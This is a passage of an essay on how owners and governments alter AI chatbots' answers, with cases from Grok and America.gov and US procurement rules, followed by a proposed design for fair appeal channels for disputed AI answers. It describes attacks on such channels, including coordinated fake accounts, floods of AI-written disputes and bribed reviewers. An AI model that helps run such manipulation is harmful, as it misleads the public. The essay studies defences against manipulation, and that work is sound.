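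Musk complained both that Zelensky controlled the poll and that raters were gaming the system, and these complaints need different evidence. If Zelensky had controlled the poll, its 57% figure would be unreliable even if every rater was honest. To show that he had, Musk needed evidence about who paid for the poll and how the pollsters chose their sample. Evidence of gaming would be in the raters' accounts and voting patterns.

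The worry about gaming had some basis. Selvam and colleagues later used ratings from up to the month before Musk's complaint to show that coordinated accounts could fake agreement between opponents. But that isn't evidence that anyone had done so on these notes. Because X publishes the ratings and also holds private data about the accounts, Musk was better placed than anyone to prove his case, but his post offered only an argument about the poll.

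Musk also had less control over the notes than over Grok. xAI can change Grok's answers with a few sentences in a prompt, but to change which notes appear, X would have to alter a scoring formula whose results outsiders can recompute, or remove notes that outsiders have already copied.

### A letter from five states

In August 2024, election officials from Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington complained to Musk that Grok had given false information about their states' ballot deadlines shortly after Joe Biden dropped out of the presidential race. They asked X to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, Fortune (2024) reported.

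X added a notice above Grok's answers about elections, directing people to Vote.gov for accurate information. The officials had asked for a different site but called both trustworthy, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot*.

A letter from five states carries more weight than a user's complaint, and Musk may have worried about the consequences of ignoring it. But the officials made the request openly, and anyone could check the deadlines in state law. The request was also narrow, since they didn't ask for Grok to favour a candidate or stop discussing the election.

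The notice would help a voter who followed the link, but Grok could still give a wrong deadline below it.

### The government chatbot that stopped answering

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask an AI about the federal government. It uses Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok, and bases its answers on official sources, some of which contradict the president. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the site said official sources did not show that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election.

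Daniel Dale, CNN's fact-checker, found that the chatbot also said official data did not support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment, and that South Korea had not stopped paying its share of the cost of American troops under Biden. The next day he wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot so that it no longer contradicted Trump, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026).

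Other reporters found a less orderly pattern. The table below combines Dale's and Weissert's findings with those in Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026), Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) and *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Straits Times.

| Time | Subject | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
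| 29 September, morning | Grocery prices | Said they had not fallen sharply (Legum) |
| During the launch event | The 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and his criminal convictions | Refused to answer (Weissert) |
| Afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused (Legum) |
| Evening | Similar questions | Answered again (Legum) |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | The 2020 election, the 6 January riot and Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused, though a colleague elsewhere was told that Biden won in 2020 (Lotz) |
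| 30 September | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Refused Dale but answered AFP (Raw Story, The Straits Times) |
| 30 September, late afternoon | The same subjects as at 9:15 am | Answered again (Lotz) |

The chatbot stopped correcting Trump for some people at some times, but not permanently. These reporters also did not find it endorsing his claim to have won in 2020. It withdrew true answers, which leaves people uninformed but doesn't directly mislead them.

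Nobody has shown who or what caused the refusals. The headline on Weissert's article says the White House made the chatbot stop, but the reporting describes only the change in its answers. David Nesting, a former government technology official, told Lotz there could be innocent explanations. An election question may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so it answers one time and refuses the next. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently. America.gov can also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours.

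Storing answers could make one accidental refusal look like a policy, because everyone who asked the same question in the next two hours might get it. But chance doesn't easily explain refusals on elections, impeachment, grocery prices and Obama's birthplace within about a day. A change in the instructions, or in a filter for political subjects, seems more likely. Even then, someone may have meant to keep the chatbot to government services and set its limits badly.

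A White House official told Dale that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide the most accurate federal information, and that the president and administration had "been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The official didn't identify any error in the chatbot's answers. The General Services Administration (GSA) did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions.

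A chatbot that helps people renew passports and find benefits has good reason to avoid political commentary, but certified election results and inflation figures are official information. If its operators want to exclude them, they can publish the rule and apply it to every president.

### Buying "truth-seeking" AI

The government also influences commercial models as a customer. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two requirements for language models that agencies buy. In December the director of the White House budget office told agencies how to apply them (Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025).

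The first requirement is *truth-seeking*. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Most fact-checkers could accept this rule as written. The second requirement is *ideological neutrality*, which bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

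Agencies must ask suppliers to give users a way to report answers that break these rules, but a general email inbox is enough. Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to write policies that let their own staff report such answers. Reporting an answer is feedback rather than an appeal, because the memo doesn't guarantee a reply, a deadline or a decision.

The Department of Energy has gone further. Its standard contract clause, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), requires suppliers to sort and deal with users' reports, including reports of factual errors, and to give the department summaries on request. Suppliers must also give written notice before making changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. These duties are useful, but the notices and summaries go to the department, not the public.

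The government also judges whether a supplier has broken the rules. If the Department of Energy "reasonably determines" that it has, the supplier gets written notice and time to fix the problem. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The budget office's memo reserves termination for suppliers that refuse to correct a breach and names no independent reviewer.

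A government that buys an AI model is also the subject of many of the model's answers. Like other customers, it normally decides whether the product meets its needs, and the supplier can usually challenge a cancelled contract in court. But suppose a model answers that Biden won in 2020 and an official reports this as partisan. The truth-seeking rule protects the answer, but the official's own side decides whether the rule applies. A company with a large contract at stake may prefer to limit its model's answers about elections.

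America.gov shows another gap in the memo. The memo covers any model an agency buys, regardless of how the agency uses it, so it presumably covers the Gemini and Grok models behind the site. But its penalties are for suppliers. If the government itself wrote an instruction that blocked true answers, the public would have no way under the memo to challenge that instruction.

The GSA, which buys for many agencies, has been drafting its own clause. The March 2026 version would have made suppliers pay for removing a system that broke the rules, without requiring the government to explain its decision or give them time to fix the problem. After industry objected, a revised version in June required written notice, the basis for the decision and a chance to fix the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision also dropped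 a phrase that named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma.

Suppliers would therefore get much of what a fair appeal needs, but the models' users would get none of it. The June text was a proposal, open for comment until August. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

### Telling a correction from an imposition

An AI's owner might edit the same line of a prompt to remove a bias or to add one. Outsiders can't see the owner's motive, but they can ask four questions about the change.

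When an owner or government wants an AI's answer changed, people can ask whether the request came with public reasons that identify an error. "The deadline you gave is wrong" identifies one. "Parroting legacy media" only describes where the answer came from, which doesn't show whether it was true.

They can also ask for evidence that anyone can check. Such evidence is harder to get when officials know something the public doesn't, such as the findings of a secret investigation. The assistant can then report the claim as the government's position and keep its own ruling unchanged until the evidence is public.

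An official web page is not always enough to settle a factual dispute. When America.gov launched, it said that the Pentagon was the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had ordered the department renamed the Department of War. It also said that recent warming was largely due to greenhouse gases from human activity, which Trump has called a hoax. A government has authority over its departments' names but not over what caused the warming. If an agency rewrote its climate page without new research, a chatbot limited to official sources might still reverse its answer.

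The same rule should apply to everyone. Musk objected to the Ukrainian poll about the country's president because he thought the president controlled it. It is fair to reject polls controlled by the person they are about, but a rule requiring independent polling would also have ruled out Trump's figure of 4%, which had no known poll behind it.

People can test a chatbot for this. The Department of Energy's clause mentions "prompt-pair" tests, which compare a model's answers to matching questions about opposing sides. Suppose someone asks America.gov to check 100 claims by Trump and 100 by Biden, all of which official data can settle. If it refuses ten from each, it is probably being cautious, but if it refuses 60 of Trump's and ten of Biden's, the refusals protect Trump, whether or not anyone intended that.

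Finally, each change should leave a visible record of the old wording, the new wording, the date and who asked for it. xAI's published prompts meet part of this standard. America.gov told Lotz that it could not share its internal instructions, so a reporter who gets a refusal can't tell a new rule from an accident. Someone other than the owner should also keep a copy of the record, because Grokipedia's log later listed accepted changes as rejected.

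An emergency may justify acting before all this is ready. xAI was right to withdraw the instruction that led to praise for Hitler, and it could publish its reasons afterwards. A change that fails these tests may still be correct, since an owner who dislikes an answer for selfish reasons can be right that it is wrong. A reviewer should therefore check the evidence again before restoring the old answer.

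## What a fair channel that resists manipulation needs

Public reasons, checkable evidence and a visible record would make it harder for an owner or a government to manipulate an answer. But users can't insist on any of them unless the company has a duty to hear objections.

### Whether a company owes anyone an appeal

The case against such a duty is that people who doubt an assistant's answer can ask another assistant or search the web. A wrong date also doesn't deprive the user of anything in the way a refused loan does. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people should be able to challenge an AI, but its examples are decisions about university places, loans and vaccines, and an answer about a video is not a decision of that kind. Every channel for objections also gives pressure groups a way to attack true answers.

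The argument from choice works only if users suspect a mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer tricky reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for one answer. When participants never learned the right answers, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right AI 67%. The researchers chose hard questions and told people not to look anything up, so users who check elsewhere should do better. But people who don't check seem to have little chance of noticing that an assistant is unreliable.

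Choice also doesn't help the people an answer describes. Wolf River Electric, the solar company that lost customers over a false AI summary, could not have protected itself by using a different search engine.

The duty to handle disputes should grow with an AI's reach and the harm its errors could do. A hobbyist who runs a chatbot for 200 users might only have to provide a working email address and correct clear errors, while the provider of an assistant that millions of people use for news should offer a full procedure. Serious harm should count even when the audience is small. A false accusation of murder seen by ten people needs a quick review, but a wrong film release date seen by ten thousand can wait.

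### What the theory asks for

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to want a channel even if the answers are good. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind, and that power becomes acceptable when the people under it can effectively challenge its use. By this reasoning, an owner who can rewrite an assistant's answers overnight needs a check even if they never abuse that power. The argument is weaker for an assistant than for a government, because an assistant can't force anyone to do anything. It is strongest where people have few other sources of information.

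According to the psychologist Tom Tyler, who studies procedural fairness, people are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them if they have had a chance to speak and the decision-maker seems neutral, treats them with respect, and gives reasons they can follow.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains Kaminski and Urban's two ways of classifying rights to contest. A contestation *rule* fixes details such as deadlines in advance, while a *standard* establishes only that people may contest and leaves the details for later. A *procedural* right covers how a challenge runs, while a *substantive* one also sets the grounds on which it can succeed. A company that promises only to "consider feedback" has offered a procedural standard and remains free to decide everything else. Users would get more from a substantive rule, such as a right to a decision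 within a week and to a correction if the evidence did not support the answer.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for a "credible second look", with an easy way to object, an impartial reviewer with a published timetable, and a remedy that fixes the problem. Abiri warns that appeals can become theatre if the company chooses which cases the reviewer hears or controls what the reviewer sees. In Abiri's view, even a good procedure can only make a company's use of power more acceptable. To justify the company having that power, the public would need a part in writing the rules.

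### What people accept as fair

People judge a procedure largely by whether they agree with the result. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and randomly varied who had supposedly made each one. On a scale with a range of 20 points, expert panels scored 1.8 points higher for legitimacy than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries of users. Agreeing with the decision raised the score by up to 7.4 points.

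*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) similarly found that getting a good result affected people's fairness ratings more than learning that the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups.

The harder test is whether people accept a decision they dislike. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a ruling on whether a post was harmfully misleading, and then to rate the legitimacy of different decision-makers from 1 to 7.

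| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 30 laypeople representative of the country, who pass a knowledge test and discuss the case | 4.2 |
| Three experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
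| A coin flip | 2.8 |

(Except in the first row, the panels did not discuss the case and the laypeople took no test.)

Respondents rated the head of the company no higher than a coin flip, and the algorithm only slightly higher. Increasing a lay jury from three people to 30 raised its rating, but increasing it to 3,000 raised it no further. Republicans preferred the best lay jury to the best expert panel, and Democrats preferred the experts, so a panel of both might be acceptable to more people than either alone. Martel and colleagues ran the survey in the summer of 2023, and opinions of algorithms may have changed now that so many people ask AI to check facts.

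Offering an appeal may not be enough to make people feel fairly treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios) tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment. According to *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), no form made the process seem fairer than any other. But the participants' appeals could never change the outcome, so the experiment is weak evidence about appeals that sometimes succeed. Who reviews an appeal does seem to matter. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research in which people thought an appeal was less fair when the original decision-maker heard it.

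### When a fair-looking process is wrong

People can trust a process that gives them false answers. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots set up to lean left or right. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after checking it.

Trust in a bot rose by about one point when it correctly called a true headline true (0.93 in one study and 1.09 in the other) and fell by about as much when it wrongly called a true headline false (0.96 and 1.02). The bot's politics made little difference, whereas Renault and colleagues found partisan reactions to Grok. The bots were right about 80–91% of the time, but participants had no reliable way to tell when they were wrong.

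A procedure can also make a decision seem more legitimate without improving it. Abiri cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which orderly legal forms made even online censorship seem more legitimate. In Martel and colleagues' survey, most types of panel seemed more legitimate if their members discussed the case. But when Carro and colleagues had judges discuss a case after an AI debate, the judges' accuracy did not improve.

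A company could therefore make its appeals more popular without correcting any more errors. It could also have accurate reviewers whom half the public distrusts. It needs to measure accuracy by checking a random sample of decisions, and acceptance by asking people who lost their appeals whether they accept the outcome.

### The requirements

**Standing.** Anyone with relevant evidence should be able to bring a dispute. If only the user or the person described could, errors that slightly harm many people would go uncorrected. Verfassungsblog points out that such harms are hard to litigate, and that public interest groups have begun to challenge AI systems instead. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* argues that groups should have rights to contest. One person's challenge can also uncover a fault that affects many others, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes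 about government decisions.

**Reasons.** The decision should name the deciding evidence and answer the challenger's main points. Otherwise people can't tell whether to give up or look for a better source. Grok's reasons for refusing the first request about Charlie Savage's biography helped a volunteer write a later request that succeeded. The reasons should be about the evidence, since a model's account of its own thinking is unreliable.

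**A stated standard of evidence.** Without one, reviewers can demand certainty for claims they dislike and accept a rumour for claims they like. Suppose that giving a wrong verdict does *c* times as much harm as withholding a right one. If *p* is the chance that the verdict is right, the assistant should give it only when:

p > c ÷ (c + 1)

If a wrong verdict is nine times as harmful (*c* = 9), the threshold is 90%. For an accusation of a crime, *c* might be 99, which puts the threshold at 99%. Below the threshold, the assistant should say the claim is unproven. The value of *c* is a moral judgement, so the company should publish it.

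The standard also has to specify who must prove what. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* puts the burden on the AI's operator. But once the operator has shown good evidence, the next challenger should have to bring something new. Otherwise the operator would have to defend every true answer from scratch each time someone challenged it.

**Independent review.** The reviewers should not have written the answer, and the owner should not be able to pick them for a case or dismiss them over a decision. Their pay should not depend on who wins. These rules guard against reviewers who share the writer's mistakes and against pressure from the owner.

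**The channel needs a deadline.** Grokipedia left suggestions undecided for about five months. Abiri says that silence should not count as a refusal, but letting the challenger win by default would be no better in disputes about facts. If the company misses the deadline, it should pay for an outside reviewer to take the case.

**A correction should reach later users**, not just the person who disputed the answer. The company should also notify the people who received the wrong answer, where it can identify them. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned whom to trust only when they found out who had been wrong, and most users never find out that an answer they received was wrong.

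**The channel needs a stable public log.** Abiri recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. For factual rulings, the register should meet the same tests as a record of an owner's changes, including having a copy held by an outside party.

**Limits on abuse.** Atreja and colleagues tested a mild limit in a Reddit community with over 29 million members. For four months, they randomly assigned banned users either to the usual appeal process or to one that first asked extra questions about their behaviour. About 70% of those asked the questions gave up, including 91.3% of those who had written abusive appeals. Moderators therefore had far fewer appeals to review from that group, but they granted roughly as many as in the other group.

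That worked because answering the questions took effort, but AI has since made such work easy. Complaints to Britain's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025 (Сизов, 2026, *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*). The researcher Chris Schmitz found 84 possible cases of such "agentic flooding" in 11 jurisdictions, though he does not claim that AI directly caused the increases. An official who handles correspondence for Britain's Labour Party said that AI was involved in half the emails the party receives, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026).

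Many of these complaints may be genuine. People who could never have written a formal complaint can now do so, and a fair channel should welcome them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has responded to a surge in complaints by asking people to send "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). For a dispute about a fact, a link and two sentences are often enough. The channel should limit how much a reviewer has to read, and sending the same point again should not give it more weight.

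### Openness, speed and disagreement

Some of these requirements conflict. A fully public log would help attackers learn what gets past the reviewers. The company can publish its standards, evidence and decisions but withhold the signals it uses to detect fake accounts. It can also describe the reviewers' qualifications without naming the reviewers. It should still let outside researchers test the defences, as X does with Community Notes. A log can also spread the falsehood it corrects. An entry about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, should not repeat the accusation next to his name.

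Reviewing disputes carefully can conflict with resolving them quickly. If an assistant gives a disputed answer 200 times an hour, it will give that answer another 9,600 times during a two-day review. The assistant could add a notice that the answer is under review, but objections alone shouldn't trigger it. A reviewer should first confirm that the new evidence is real and relevant, which might take 15 minutes.

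Whether the assistant should give one verdict or show the disagreement depends partly on how much the reviewers agree. Suppose three reviewers each judge a claim true or false, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them would agree 68% of the time, close to the rate that Renault and colleagues first measured among human fact-checkers. When all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which is below the 90% threshold, so the assistant should set out both positions and the evidence for each.

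Such a panel would split on 48% of its cases, leaving them without a verdict. That doubt can reduce trust in a claim even when it is true. In one of He and colleagues' two studies, trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points when the bot labelled them "unverifiable", though in the other it rose by 0.19.

### A design for 100,000 disputes a day

If users disputed 100,000 of an assistant's answers every day and a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours a day, which would require about 3,100 reviewers working eight hours each.

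Many of those people will be disputing the same thing. If software can group the disputes into 5,000 distinct claims, the work falls to 1,250 hours and about 160 reviewers. Grouping also means people who raise the same objection get the same decision. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) treats this consistency as part of a fair procedure, along with transparency and having a voice. To preserve people's voice, the reviewer should see every distinct argument in the group, and anyone should be able to object that the software has put their dispute in the wrong group.

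A single 15-minute review isn't enough for every claim. This version, with invented numbers, adds more careful stages:

| Stage | Cases a day | Time for each case | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review by one person | 5,000 | 15 minutes | 156 |
| Two more reviewers for hard or harmful claims | 1,000 | 2 hours in total | 250 |
| Outside panel of three, if someone appeals | 50 | 15 hours in total | 94 |
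| Check of randomly chosen answers | 400 | 15 minutes | 13 |

The total is 513 reviewers and 4,100 hours a day. At $50 an hour, that comes to about $75 million a year, or roughly $2 for each disputed answer. A large AI company could afford this but a small one couldn't, which is another reason the duty should grow with a company's reach.

The random check costs little and is the only stage that measures how often the assistant is wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong, one day's sample would usually give an estimate between 3% and 7%. A month of samples would narrow that range to between about 4.6% and 5.4%.

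How much work grouping saves depends on how much the disputes overlap. If most are about private individuals or local businesses, there might be 60,000 distinct claims a day, and the first stage alone would need 1,875 reviewers. AI could do some of the searching. Martel suggests that AI systems handle well-known myths and send human fact-checkers breaking news and other claims the systems can't easily verify (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*).

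### The Boston video, with a flood

Suppose this system had existed when Grok misdated MSNBC's video of the Boston rally. By mid-morning, 600 people have disputed the answer. Most write only that it is wrong, but one attaches another channel's live recording of the same crowd. The software groups the 600 disputes under one claim, that the video dates from 2017. It separates out complaints about whether the turnout was "massive" and answers them with an explanation of the word instead of a verdict.

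A reviewer opens the recording, confirms it shows the same scene and adds the "under review" notice. Because many people are asking about the video, two more reviewers examine it separately. MSNBC's statement goes into the file, marked as coming from an interested party. All three conclude that the video is from 18 October 2025. The company changes the entry the assistant consults, tests the question in different wordings, notifies the people who got the wrong date and publishes the decision in the log.

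That night, a campaign sends 50,000 AI-written disputes, each worded differently, to claim that the video is old. Reading them all would take 12,500 hours, three times the system's daily capacity. But they all concern a claim that reviewers have already decided, so only new evidence can reopen it. The disputes contain 40 links, which the software reduces to six distinct sources by removing copies. A reviewer checks these in an hour and a half and finds that none shows the same scene, so the answer stays as it is, without a notice.

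The campaign then tries to avoid the grouping by disputing 20,000 unrelated answers. Limiting disputes per account would barely slow it down, because accounts are easy to get. A better defence is to review disputes in order of how many people are getting the answer and how much harm it could do, which puts bogus disputes about obscure answers at the back of the queue. To move up, the campaign has to dispute popular answers, and those disputes are the easiest to group. It could also fake popularity by asking the same questions repeatedly, so the system should count only questions from established accounts.

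This order would be unfair to someone few people ask about, such as a plumber whom the assistant has falsely accused of fraud. The system could reserve a fifth of its first reviews, or 1,000 a day, for people who prove that an answer is about them.

Bribing reviewers would be harder than flooding them, since the system assigns cases at random. If the campaign controlled 5% of the reviewers, it would control all three reviewers in only about one case in 8,000. But it would control at least one in 14% of cases, and one dissenter is enough to make the system show disagreement instead of a clear verdict. MSNBC, or anyone else with the recording, could then appeal to the outside panel.

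Finally, suppose the assistant's owner announces that the video is from 2017 after all. The owner can file a dispute with evidence like everyone else. The owner would still be able to change the answer without a dispute, but the outside copy of the log would still contain the panel's decision and the recording that contradicts the owner.
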